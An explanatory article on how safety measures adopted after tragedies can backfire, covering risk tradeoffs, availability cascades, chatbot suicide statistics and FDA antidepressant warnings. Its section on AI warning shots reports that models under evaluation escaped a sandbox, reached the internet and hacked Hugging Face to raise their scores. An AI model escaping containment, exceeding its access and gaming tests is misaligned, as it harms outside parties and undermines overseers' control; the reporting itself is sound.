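# Unintended consequences of safety measures adopted in response to tragedy

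## What does it mean for a safety measure to backfire?

Companies and governments often respond to a widely reported death or disaster with a safeguard, such as a warning label, a ban or a product change. Such a measure is a *reactive safeguard*, and the death, accident or scandal that prompted it is the *triggering incident*. The US Food and Drug Administration's suicide warnings on antidepressants are a long-disputed example, and AI companies have added safeguards to chatbots after users died. Some reactive safeguards save lives, some do nothing, and some may do more harm than they prevent.

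The harm a safeguard causes is hard to notice because people are watching for the harm it was meant to prevent. Suppose a patient dies after taking a medicine, newspapers report the death, and the regulator orders a warning. Officials then watch for similar deaths, and if fewer follow, they conclude that the warning worked. Meanwhile, some patients read the warning and go without a treatment they needed. Their illnesses get worse one at a time, in different places, with no obvious link to the warning, so the harm goes unnoticed unless someone sets out to count these cases.

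*Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995), a set of case studies from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, distinguishes two kinds of risk. The *target risk* is the harm a safeguard is meant to reduce, and a *countervailing risk* is a harm the safeguard creates or increases. Graham and Wiener's method, risk tradeoff analysis, weighs the two against each other before a policy is chosen. A safeguard's *net effect* is the change in total harm across everyone affected, counting both kinds of risk, and the safeguard *backfires* when that total goes up.

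Countervailing risks are common, so finding one is weak evidence that a safety measure backfired. In 1997 the US road safety regulator reported that passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, and that driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, uses those figures to show that protective rules have side effects, as medicines do. Passenger airbags did create a countervailing risk to children, but by these figures they prevented 132 more deaths than they caused.

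Wiener describes a review of more than 30,000 hospital records from New York State, which found that medical care had injured patients in 3.7% of hospital stays. Scaled up to the whole country, the findings implied over 150,000 deaths a year, far more than road accidents caused. Most of the injuries (72.3%) involved no error by a physician, so a harmful side effect does not prove that anyone was careless. Nor does the death total show that hospitals do more harm than good, because it leaves out the patients they cured.

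### How to calculate the net effect

The arithmetic is short:

**change in total harm = the sum, over all groups, of (people in the group × change in each person's risk)**

A fall in risk counts as a negative number. In an invented population of one million, 10,000 people each face a 1 in 1,000 risk of some serious harm, so without a safeguard about 10 of them will suffer it. A new measure cuts their risk by 20%, to 1 in 1,250, and so averts 2 harms. It also raises the risk of the other 990,000 people by 1 in 200,000 each.

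| Group | People | Change in each person's risk | Change in expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target group | 10,000 | −1 in 5,000 | −2.00 |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | +1 in 200,000 | +4.95 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | +2.95 |

The measure has backfired because it caused 2.95 more harms than it prevented. Its supporters may still have been truthful, since it did spare some people, and a study of only the 10,000 would correctly show that their risk fell by a fifth.

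Everyone else outnumbers the target group by 99 to 1, so the whole benefit is cancelled if their risk rises by 1 in 495,000, which is one ninety-ninth of the fall in the target group's risk. Wiener makes the same point about preventive medicine, where immunisation programmes and precautionary antibiotics can expose far more people to side effects than treating the sick does.

A rise that small would also be very hard to detect. If the 990,000 already faced a risk of 1 in 10,000 from other causes, they would suffer about 99 harms anyway, and chance alone would typically move that count by about 10 in either direction, roughly twice the extra 4.95.

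People can go wrong in three ways when they apply the formula to real measures. The first is to put in the whole risk instead of the *change* in risk, as critics of a rule sometimes do. Wiener's example is the clean-up of toxic waste sites, which exposes workers to injury. Those workers would have run some risk in other jobs, so the formula should count only the difference.

Side effects can also be good. In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, Rascoff and Revesz (2002) object that the method focuses on a rule's accidental harms and neglects its accidental benefits, and they propose a matching "ancillary benefit analysis". The formula can include both, since an accidental benefit is a lower risk for another group. An analyst who omits these groups can wrongly conclude that a worthwhile rule backfired.

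Finally, the sum treats every harm as equally bad. That is reasonable when all the harms are deaths. Otherwise someone has to decide, for example, how many infections are as bad as one cancer. One chapter of *Risk vs. Risk* dealt with proposals to put less chlorine in public water supplies, which would lower cancer risks but raise the risk of waterborne disease. According to Esty's review of the book, *What's the Risk in Risk?*, the chapter concluded that the extra disease would probably overwhelm the benefit. The exact weight given to each harm matters little when the gap is that wide, but it decides the answer in a close case.

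### Who bears the harm

Graham and Wiener classify countervailing risks by the kind of harm and by who suffers it. In a *risk offset*, the measure brings back some of the same harm to the same people. Fuel-efficient cars are cheaper to run, so their owners drive more. In a *risk substitution*, people exchange one danger for a different one, as they would if their water contained less chlorine. (Plain *substitution* is narrower and means that people deprived of one option turn to another, which may be more dangerous.) A *risk transfer* moves the same kind of harm to other people. Early airbags did this by protecting adults in crashes but killing some children. In a *risk transformation*, both the harm and the victims are different. A ban on asbestos, meant to prevent cancers, might remove the best lining for car brakes and so cause road deaths, a possibility that Wiener lists without vouching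 for it.

When a safety measure shifts harm onto different people, it can help the group it was meant to help and still leave the population worse off. The harm can also go unnoticed for longer. Esty highlights the book's account of "omitted voices", people outside a regulator's remit or too thinly spread to organise, whose losses the regulator does not consider. Sometimes the neglected group is also poor. If a well-organised neighbourhood blocks an incinerator, the incinerator may go to a neighbourhood with less political influence.

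Two safeguards with the same net effect can still differ in whether the people harmed were children, whether they had any say, and whether they gained anything in return. A government might reasonably reject a measure that saves 164 people and kills 32 children, or at least keep looking for a better one. Wiener notes that weaker airbags would kill fewer children but also save fewer adults, which trades one risk for the other. A "smart" airbag that did better on both counts would avoid this trade-off, and Graham and Wiener call such a change "risk-superior". Wiener argues that regulators should aim for the largest possible gap between the target risk they remove and the countervailing risk they add. He rejects both "do no harm" as a rule and ignoring side effects.

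### Failure, expense and backfire

Complaints about safety rules often treat different problems as the same. A safeguard *succeeds* if it reduces total harm without imposing too great a burden. It may have *no effect*. It may *succeed but impose a heavy burden*, reducing harm but taking so much money, time or convenience that people could fairly ask whether it was worth it. It *backfires* only if total harm rises, so a useless or extravagant rule deserves criticism but has not backfired.

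All of these occur in practice. Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, surveys research on "nudges", measures such as warnings, reminders and default settings that steer people without forbidding anything. Some have large effects, many have modest ones, and some have no measurable effect. Some work but leave people worse off in other ways, and a few produce the opposite of what their designers intended. In one alleged case of that last result, Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes argued that enrolling American workers automatically in retirement plans could lower total savings even as it raised enrollment, because the default contribution was only 3% of pay and many workers would have chosen more for themselves.

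Wiener wants to keep the cost of a safety measure separate from its countervailing risk, whereas some economists convert the cost of a rule into deaths, reasoning that poorer households have shorter lives. He gives the example of a morning shower. The cost is the time and hot water, which the bather could have used for something else. The countervailing risk is slipping, which would be just as dangerous if the water were free. A cheap safeguard can therefore have much more serious side effects than a very expensive one. Cutting the cost may even increase the risk, as when a bather hurries to save time.

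### Hirschman's caution

The claim that a safety measure has backfired is a form of one of the oldest arguments against reform. In his lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1988) traced the argument's history and named it the *perversity thesis*, the claim that an attempt to improve something will make that very thing worse. He found it in attacks on the French Revolution, then on universal suffrage, then on the welfare state. He also identified two other stock objections, the futility thesis, which holds that a reform will change nothing, and the jeopardy thesis, which holds that it will endanger some earlier achievement.

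Perversity, in Hirschman's sense, is narrower than backfire because the measure must worsen the same thing the reformers hoped to improve. If the 4.95 extra harms in the invented example were of a different kind from the 2 averted, the measure would have backfired without being perverse.

Hirschman accepted that perverse effects exist, but thought them much rarer than critics claim. He thought that when a measure has a bad side effect, usually "some positive margin survives". For example, some drivers may take less care because seatbelts make them feel protected, a response known as *risk compensation*. This may cause some additional accidents, but Hirschman thought it quite unlikely that total fatal accidents would rise. Economists often call risk compensation the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman's 1975 study, but Sunstein points out that Peltzman found futility, not perversity.

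A mistaken belief that a measure has backfired can also do damage. Critics of the English Poor Laws argued that relief encouraged idleness and so produced the poverty it was supposed to relieve. In 1834 Parliament acted on that argument and made the workhouse the only form of public assistance. The results were so harsh that the argument fell into disrepute for decades. In Colombia, Hirschman often encountered the claim that a 1936 land reform had led landowners to evict the tenants it was meant to help. After studying the historical record, he concluded that critics had defamed the law and that it had done considerable good.

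Researchers who study side effects mostly share this caution. Wiener considers it almost certain that three decades of risk regulation had helped more than hurt, and warns that some claimed tradeoffs are exaggerated and that each needs its own empirical study. Whipple, in *Redistributing Risk*, concedes that nobody knows how often rules merely move risk around, and that many rules, perhaps most, work without conspicuously doing so. Returning to the subject in *The American Prospect*, Hirschman described a memorandum on American child-support policy that listed every way fathers might evade automatic deductions from their wages, from taking undeclared work to assuming a new identity. He commented that imagining such reactions tells us very little about how often they will happen.

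Critics can also make the charge of "reactionary rhetoric" reflexively. Sunstein applied it to Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who had argued that nudges draw support away from larger reforms. Chater and Loewenstein (2023) replied in *The rhetoric of reaction extended* that this was "a rather striking rhetorical move", since Hirschman had been writing about powerful interests resisting change, whereas the two of them wanted more of it. Calling an argument reactionary does not refute it, so it is better to turn the claim into a testable hypothesis and test it, as Sunstein himself recommends.

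Hirschman's optimism also seems to suit some measures better than others. The seatbelt case is largely an offset, in which a side effect reduces a benefit, and some of the benefit plausibly remains. Nothing similar limits the total harm when a small harm is spread over a population 99 times the size of the target group. Hirschman also expected perverse effects to be rare only to the extent that policymaking is repetitive and incremental, so that officials learn from earlier results and correct their mistakes. A rule written in the weeks after a death and never revisited does not meet that condition.

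## Why do tragedies lead to quick safety rules?

One widely reported death can produce a new safety rule within weeks, while a hazard that kills far more people, one at a time, may go unregulated for years. This is partly because of how people judge danger. The other causes are political, since alarm spreads from person to person and officials face more blame for some mistakes than for others.

### How people judge danger

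People often estimate how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) calls this shortcut the availability heuristic. In one experiment, listeners heard a recorded list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners who judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names, because those names were easier to remember. Other listeners recalled an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the other 20.

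People likewise give more weight to deaths in the news than to deaths that nobody reports. Read the Sequences' *Availability* describes a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues in which people thought homicide killed more people than suicide, when suicide was twice as common.

The heuristic usually works, since common events tend to be easier to recall, but it can make people complacent about disasters they have not seen. Tversky and Kahneman cite the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people managing flood plains prepared for losses no bigger than those from recent floods. A safeguard designed after one disaster may likewise fail to protect people from the next.

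People also care more about a particular victim than about a statistical one. When a child named Jessica McClure was trapped in a Texas well, the public sent her family over $700,000, which might have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive care. But donors may have been responding to her name and story. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) tested the effect with recipients the donors knew nothing about. They gave 76 students $10 each, then took the money back from half of them by lottery. Each student who kept the $10 could share it with one who had lost it, chosen by drawing a number from a bag. Students who drew the number before deciding how much to share gave $3.42 on average, while those who decided first gave $2.12.

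In a second experiment, people gave $2.93 towards a house for a poor family if the charity had already chosen the family, and $2.33 if it had not. That difference was only just statistically significant, and later work casts some doubt on the effect. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated a related experiment in 2023 with about 1,000 people, they found no extra giving to identified victims. In the original version of that experiment, reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), teaching people about the bias made them give less to identified victims and no more to statistical ones, so total giving fell.

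Strong emotion can also make people ignore how unlikely an outcome is, which Sunstein named *probability neglect* in a 2002 article. He drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, in which people would typically pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful electric shock, they would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance and $10 to avoid a 99% chance, so a risk 99 times as large raised the price by less than half. A rare but horrifying death may therefore create nearly as much demand for action as a common one. Sunstein (2001) concluded in *The Laws of Fear* that sensible law should follow statistical evidence instead of ordinary people's judgments of risk.

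### How alarm spreads

These errors matter more because many people make the same ones. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how a whole society can come to share a fear. In an *availability cascade*, hearing a belief often makes it seem more plausible, so more people repeat it. Some people know little about the subject and reasonably treat others' opinions as evidence. Others have doubts but keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Activists, companies and politicians can set off a cascade deliberately by drawing attention to a striking case.

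Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a dump that held more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. The canal overflowed in 1976, and local newspapers began to report residents' fears. In early 1978, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements but judged them no threat. Lois Gibbs, a resident, went door to door, organised protests and eventually appeared on national television. After residents shouted at Governor Hugh Carey that he was killing their children, Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families at the state's expense.

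In 1980 someone leaked a study that reported chromosomal abnormalities in 11 of 36 Love Canal residents. *The New York Times* put it on the front page before other scientists had reviewed it, and they later found it flawed. An expert panel appointed by New York Governor Hugh Carey endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but its findings had little effect on what followed. People who questioned the reports risked being accused of a cover-up. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which called for spending $1.6 billion on waste sites over five years.

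By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein concluded that nobody had proved that Love Canal ever posed a significant risk to anyone. Some of the other dumps may still have been dangerous. Kuran and Sunstein also accept that such campaigns often do good by forcing attention onto neglected problems. True beliefs can spread the same way as false ones, so evidence of a cascade does not show that the alarm was mistaken.

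### Unequal blame

A regulator can err by approving a product that harms people or by keeping out one that would have helped them. Reporters can usually name the people harmed by an approved product, but those harmed by the lack of one are much harder to find, because a patient who dies of an untreated disease seldom knows that a drug held up in review would have worked.

In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, complained that he could find no case in the agency's history of a congressional committee investigating its failure to approve a new drug, while hearings criticising its approvals had been too frequent to count. An official who approves a drug as harmful as thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects, can expect public disgrace, but one who delays a good drug for two years will probably hear nothing about it.

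The same imbalance affects decisions about products already on sale. Officials who decline to add a warning will be blamed if another patient dies, but few people will blame them for the hidden harm of a warning that puts patients off treatment. Adding the warning is therefore safer for officials even when it is more dangerous for patients. Small and Loewenstein note that judging a decision after the event makes blame more prominent, since nobody can take responsibility in advance for every possible tragedy. The economists Viscusi and Gayer argue more generally that government policies are subject to behavioural and political biases of their own.

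The people a safety measure kills can be easier to identify than the people it saves, even when the numbers of both are public. For example, investigators could identify the children whom early passenger airbags had killed, but nobody could say which surviving passengers the airbags had saved.

Blame does not always lead to more regulation. A company that makes money from a product has reason to resist restrictions on it, and officials may fear the company more than they fear the public.

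### The missing denominator

News reports of deaths linked to a product usually omit how many people use it and how many of them would have died anyway. In the United States, about 14 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, a chatbot service with 100 million adult users would see this many suicides among them if it had no effect at all:

**100,000,000 × 14 ÷ 100,000 = 14,000 a year, or about 270 a week**

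The real figure for adults would be somewhat higher because the national rate includes children, who rarely die by suicide. The table also shows two scenarios in which the service changes every user's risk by a tenth.

| Effect of the service on suicide risk | Suicides among users in a year | Suicides in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 10% | 12,600 | about 242 |
| None | 14,000 | about 269 |
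| Raises it by 10% | 15,400 | about 296 |

Suppose journalists find 20 users who died by suicide after long conversations with the chatbot. They could easily have found 20 such cases in any row of the table, including the one where the service saves 1,400 lives a year. A list of cases therefore cannot show whether the service raises or lowers the risk of suicide.

To find out whether using a product is connected to deaths, a researcher needs four counts: users who died, users who did not, non-users who died and non-users who did not. News reports cover a small part of the first group. Tversky and Kahneman describe several studies in which people made the mistake of judging whether a symptom indicated a disease by how often the two occurred together, paying little attention to cases where either was absent.

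Even all four counts could be misleading, because people who confide in a chatbot may already be at higher risk. In *Chatbot Safety*, the psychiatrist Thomas Insel estimated in early 2026 that about 160 million people were seeking psychological support from ChatGPT. He noted that roughly half of the people who die by suicide are in treatment for a mental disorder, which is unsurprising because mental disorders raise the risk of suicide. He thought some deaths were to be expected among so many users, and that the real question was whether chatbots made things better or worse.

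Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* goes further and argues that experts know too little about suicide for anyone to attribute a death to a chatbot. According to one review it cites, about half of the people who die by suicide had denied suicidal intent in the preceding week or month. But the article concedes that some conversations could make a crisis worse, and a transcript may show how. Developers could recognise a fault without knowing the national suicide rate if their chatbot urged a user to hide their distress from their family or falsely stated that a human counsellor was taking over.

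Overall totals can hide such faults. If a service prevented 300 suicides and caused 100, it would lower the total by 200, but its developers should still try to prevent the 100. Air-crash investigators likewise examine each accident for a defect, even though flying is already very safe. But investigators can't tell from the details of a case how common the fault is, or whether the proposed repair would do harm elsewhere.

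### The case for acting quickly

A government that waits for better evidence may lose its chance to act. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that major reforms happen when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics come together. He called these brief opportunities *policy windows*. Thomas Birkland later studied how "focusing events", such as oil spills and earthquakes, push a problem onto the political agenda and help groups that already wanted change.

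Superfund fits this account. The EPA had begun drafting a law on contaminated sites before Love Canal became national news, but Kuran and Sunstein consider the publicity crucial to its passage. In 1982, the EPA published an exhaustive study of the neighbourhood that found no evidence of environmental contamination. If Congress had waited for the study, supporters of the law would have lost their best example and perhaps the law as well. Whether losing the law would have been harmful depends on how much good it did at other sites.

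Delay can also lead to deaths. If a safeguard would prevent two deaths a week, about 208 people would die unnecessarily during a two-year study before its adoption. The same delay would save about 208 people if the safeguard would instead cause two deaths a week. *Precautions against What?* (Sunstein, 2005) emphasises that precautions can create hazards of their own, so urgency alone does not justify adopting a safeguard quickly. The case for speed is strongest when a safeguard is likely to help and easy to reverse.

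Regulators can sometimes get evidence about a safety measure only by adopting it. Nobody can measure how people respond to a warning before it is issued, and experiments with volunteers may not predict how millions of ordinary users will behave. Adopting a measure quickly can supply the missing evidence if someone plans from the start to collect it.

### Warning shots in AI governance

In debates about AI, a *warning shot* is an incident that does limited harm but alerts people to a much larger danger. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that pauses, deployment restrictions and mandatory oversight may become politically discussable only after such an incident. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". But the essay warns that a good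 response is far from guaranteed.

One such incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities. The models escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for information that would raise their scores. On 26 August, OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which called the break-in a "warning shot" to OpenAI and the world, as Muncaster reported in *OpenAI* (2026).

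In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. An anonymous employee said in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) that related incidents "have been happening for a while" and that staff always tried to patch them. The writer Gwern had anticipated this pattern, arguing that people can dismiss almost any near miss as a minor bug because, by definition, nothing terrible happened.

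Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, makes a similar case in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. She imagines an AI system that kills thousands of intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest. Elmore concludes that campaigners must explain the danger beforehand for people to recognise it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay that favours halting frontier AI development, adds that crises often lead to whichever policies are ready and look easy. It cites COVID-19 as a wasted warning, since the pandemic killed at least 15 million people and led to surprisingly little preparation for the next one.

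California and New York already required AI companies to disclose safety incidents, but only those that risked more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Booth reports that OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to reveal the break-in. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version legislators first passed would have required disclosure, but that lobbying by OpenAI and others had weakened it.

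The first big policy fight after the incident was over open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, although the models that attacked Hugging Face were closed ones, which outsiders cannot download. Within days, dozens of companies were campaigning against a possible ban on open-weights models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) explains that safety advocates feared these models would match the abilities of the models that carried out the attack within three to six months, and that users could strip out their safeguards.

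## Why were antidepressants given suicide warnings, and what followed?

The suicide warnings on American antidepressants began with a British television programme. In October 2002 the BBC's *Panorama* broadcast a documentary about the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Seroxat in the United Kingdom and Paxil in the United States. The filmmakers claimed that the drug could cause severe mood changes that led some people to harm themselves, and that nobody had adequately warned patients or doctors. About 4.5 million people watched, and a second programme in May 2003 told patients' stories. In *A Tragic Unintended Consequence*, Khan, Arora and Prasad (2026) credit these programmes with drawing the FDA's attention to the drug. However, they think the warning the FDA eventually issued did more harm than good and want it removed.

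The FDA could check the claim using existing data. A 1997 law had rewarded drug companies for testing adult medicines on children, so they held the results of many trials, some never published. According to the FDA's own account by Rados, a May 2003 report on the paroxetine trials suggested that the drug might increase *suicidality*, a term that covers suicidal thoughts and behaviour but not death by suicide.

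In mid-2003 the British medicines regulator said nobody under 18 should take paroxetine. Within days the FDA advised against giving it to depressed young people until officials had examined more data (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, *Duty to Warn*, 2020). The FDA also asked the makers of other antidepressants for their results, and in October it announced that preliminary data pointed to the same risk. British authorities went further and advised against every antidepressant except Prozac for children and adolescents (HealthDay, *Antidepressants May Be Tied to Modest Suicide Risk in Children*).

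### What the trials found

An FDA epidemiologist, Andrew Mosholder, reviewed 22 trials with 4,250 young patients. He found that those on antidepressants were nearly twice as likely to become suicidal as those on placebo, according to MDedge. But the drug companies had recorded these events inconsistently, and some did not look like suicidality. One record listed a child slapping herself in the face as a suicide attempt.

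The FDA therefore sent the reports to specialists at Columbia University, who classified them all under one standard scheme without knowing which patients had taken a drug and which a placebo. Otherwise, a reviewer who already suspected the drugs might have classified an ambiguous injury as a suicide attempt more often when the patient was taking a drug.

The work took several months, and some people grew impatient. Thomas Laughren, an FDA team leader, told Rados that a mistake in either direction would have serious consequences. If the FDA missed a real danger, doctors would trust the drugs too much, and if it raised a false alarm, they might use the drugs too little. So the agency had recognised the main risk of a boxed warning before it ordered one.

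The final analysis combined 24 trials, which lasted up to four months and included more than 4,400 patients, none of whom died by suicide. About 4% of the patients on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo, or one extra case for every 50 patients treated.

Researchers often report such a result as an *odds ratio*. A 4% risk means odds of 4 to 96, and a 2% risk means odds of 2 to 98. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.04. Analysts who pool trials usually compare drug with placebo inside each trial and then average the results, so their figure can differ from this one. Spielmans and colleagues give a pooled odds ratio of 1.71 for 23 of the trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.14 to 2.77. The 1.71 is probably a misprint for 1.78, since an odds ratio is normally the geometric mean of the two ends of its interval. *Changes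 in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) cites a relative risk of 1.95 from a later published version of the analysis, with an interval of 1.28 to 2.98.

Both of these intervals lie entirely above 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the pooled result, although Khan and colleagues write that the FDA's advisers never saw statistically significant evidence of suicidality. In a briefing on adult trials, the FDA (2006) called the data on children "the first systematic demonstration of a causal link".

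The trials recorded no suicides, but they were too small and short for that to be very reassuring. At the US average of 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, you would expect about 0.2 suicides among 4,400 people followed for four months. Even if the drugs had doubled the risk, the trials would probably have recorded none. Spielmans and colleagues add that most of the trials excluded actively suicidal patients, and that participants saw clinicians much more regularly than ordinary patients do. On the other hand, most of the recorded events were suicidal thoughts, not attempts, and the trials were not designed to measure either.

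### What the FDA asked doctors to do

KFF Health News' *FDA Orders Black Box Warning on Antidepressants’ Suicide Risks for Children* reports that an advisory panel voted 15 to 8 in September 2004 for a *boxed warning*, the most prominent kind the FDA places on a drug label. On 15 October the FDA ordered the makers of all antidepressants to add one, in *Suicidality in Children and Adolescents Being Treated With Antidepressant Medications* (2004). Labels had to carry the warning from January 2005.

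The boxed text stated that antidepressants increase the risk of suicidality in children and adolescents, and that anyone considering the drugs for a young patient must balance that risk against the clinical need. Doctors were to watch new patients closely for worsening symptoms, suicidality or unusual changes in behaviour, and to advise families to do the same and stay in touch with the prescriber. The text also had to state whether the drug was approved for any use in children.

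The warnings were meant mainly to prompt closer monitoring. In its advisory, the FDA asked for daily observation by families and frequent contact with the physician, especially in the first few months and whenever the dose changed. "We're not telling prescribers not to use these drugs," Laughren said. "But if they do, they have to watch these kids." Two decades later, in a reply to Khan and colleagues, the agency gave a more specific reason. A doctor whose patient gets worse soon after starting an antidepressant may assume the drug has not worked yet and raise the dose, even though the drug may be causing the decline.

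The public heard a simpler message. A *New York Times* headline in September 2004 read "FDA links drugs to being suicidal". Lu and colleagues cite an analysis that found many news stories relied on anecdotes and stressed the drugs' danger to children.

In May 2007 the FDA extended the warning to young adults up to age 24. It also began urging doctors and the public to consider the risk of untreated depression alongside the risk of the drugs.

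### How an interrupted time series works

Researchers could not assign some people to hear about the warnings and others not to, so they had to infer the warnings' effect from records kept before and after them. Simply comparing the two periods can mislead because antidepressant use among young people was rising before 2003. Use could have ended up no lower than before even if the warnings had deterred many patients.

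An *interrupted time series* deals with this by comparing an outcome's level and trend before and after a dated change. In its basic form, the model is:

**Y = b0 + b1·time + b2·after + b3·time since change**

Y is the outcome in each period, such as the percentage of adolescents who received an antidepressant in a given quarter. "Time" counts the quarters from the start of the study. "After" is 0 before the change and 1 afterwards, and "time since change" is 0 until the change and then counts the quarters that follow it. The computer chooses the four coefficients that best fit the records:

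- **b0** is the level at the start of the study.
- **b1** is the trend before the change, as an amount per quarter.
- **b2** is the sudden jump or drop when the change takes effect.
- **b3** is how much steeper or shallower the trend becomes afterwards.

If the old trend had continued without the change, the outcome would have followed b0 + b1·time. The estimated effect is the sum of the other two terms.

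Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of adolescents take an antidepressant at the start and that this share rises by 0.03 percentage points a quarter. After 16 quarters, a warning is issued. Use immediately drops by 0.4 points, then falls another 0.04 points further below the old trend each quarter. Eight quarters after the warning, use would have reached 2.72% on the old trend. The immediate drop removes 0.4 points and the gradual decline relative to the trend removes another 0.32, leaving 2%. Use is therefore the same as at the start, but 26% below the level expected from the old trend.

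The estimate depends on how well the old trend predicts what would have happened without the warning. If growth had been about to slow anyway, some of the shortfall would be wrongly attributed to the warning. The method is most convincing when an outcome changes abruptly at the time of the warning, because few other causes would produce such a change at that moment.

### What happened to treatment and suicide attempts

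Lu and colleagues applied this method to records from 11 health plans in 12 states. They followed about 1.1 million adolescents aged 10 to 17, 1.4 million young adults aged 18 to 29 and 5 million adults aged 30 to 64. They included the older adults as a comparison group because the FDA had not aimed the warnings at them.

The records ran from 2000 to 2010, but data on deaths stopped in 2008. Because the FDA issued its warnings in stages, the researchers left out the five quarters from late 2003 to the end of 2004, when the advisories and news coverage were spreading. They compared the quarters before and after that gap, adjusted for seasonal patterns, and allowed the later trend to curve.

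The researchers included everyone in the health plans, not just people diagnosed with depression, because earlier studies had shown that diagnoses also fell after the warnings. If they had followed only diagnosed patients, the makeup of the group would have changed along with the outcome.

Health plans do not record suicide attempts reliably, so the researchers used hospital admissions and emergency visits for poisoning by psychotropic drugs (drugs that affect the mind) as a proxy. In an earlier validation study, about 80% of nonfatal poisonings of this kind were suicide attempts, but these attempts made up only 38% of all suicide attempts.

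The table gives the estimated changes in the second year after the warnings, compared with projections from earlier trends. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Age group | Antidepressant use | Psychotropic drug poisonings | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | −31.0% (−33.0 to −29.0) | +21.7% (4.9 to 38.5) | No change detected |
| 18–29 | −24.3% (−25.4 to −23.2) | +33.7% (26.9 to 40.4) | No change detected |
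| 30–64 | −14.5% (−16.0 to −12.9) | +5.2% (−6.5 to 16.9) | No change detected |

These percentages represent fairly small shares of the population. In a quarter, 696 fewer adolescents per 100,000 received an antidepressant than the earlier trend predicted, which implies a rate of about 1.55% instead of about 2.25%. Poisonings rose by about 2 per 100,000 adolescents and 4 per 100,000 young adults, or roughly 77 extra cases among the 2.5 million young people. The true number of extra suicide attempts could be higher, because the proxy misses many attempts.

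The evidence for the fall in treatment is stronger than the evidence for the rise in poisonings. The confidence interval for adolescent poisonings extends down to an increase of only 5%. When the researchers counted poisonings by drugs of any kind, they still found a rise of 13.9% among adolescents but no change among young adults, who had the larger increase on the main measure.

The finding of no change in suicides is weak evidence either way. At the rates in the study, roughly three to nine of the 1.1 million adolescents died by suicide each quarter, so a rise or fall of a fifth would usually have meant about one death more or fewer, which the researchers could not have distinguished from chance.

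Lu and colleagues found no further abrupt fall in antidepressant use in any age group after the warning was extended to young adults in 2007. Use among adolescents partly recovered after 2008 but stayed below its 2004 level. The researchers suggest that the original alarm may have faded or that the FDA's more balanced message may have helped.

### Adults the warning did not cover

The first warnings concerned patients under 18, but antidepressant use also fell by 14.5% among people aged 30 to 64. An earlier study of primary care found that adult depression treatment fell after the FDA's advisory about children. The warnings therefore affected the comparison group too, so it cannot show what would have happened to antidepressant use without them.

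The results for adults also make the results for young people harder to explain. In absolute terms, antidepressant use fell most among adults, by 1,621 people per 100,000. Among the young, there was about one extra poisoning for every 300 to 350 people who went without an antidepressant in a quarter. At the same ratio, adults would have had about 5 extra poisonings per 100,000, but the estimated increase was 0.5, and the top of its confidence interval was 1.6. Either losing treatment is much more dangerous for the young than for older adults, or something else contributed to the rise in poisonings.

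### The 2024 review

A decade later, Soumerai, Koppel, Naci and colleagues (2024), in *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, reviewed the research on the warnings. They found 34 studies of depression and suicide-related outcomes and included 11, all of which measured abrupt changes in trends after the warnings, which a simple before-and-after comparison cannot do. Soumerai was also the principal investigator of the 2014 study by Lu and colleagues, so the review is not a fully independent check on it.

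Only one of the 11 studies examined whether doctors monitored their patients more closely, as the FDA wanted, and it found no evidence that they did. Fewer than 5% of young patients saw their doctors as often as the FDA recommended, the same share as before the warnings, according to The Hospitalist. Soumerai and colleagues acknowledged that with so little research, "caution must accompany conclusions about such monitoring", HMP Global Learning Network reports.

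There was more evidence on treatment. In four studies covering more than 12 million patients, doctor visits for depression and diagnoses of it had been rising before the warnings, then fell abruptly by 20% to 45%. In seven studies, antidepressant treatment fell by 20% to 50%. Some of the declines also appeared in comparison groups of adults.

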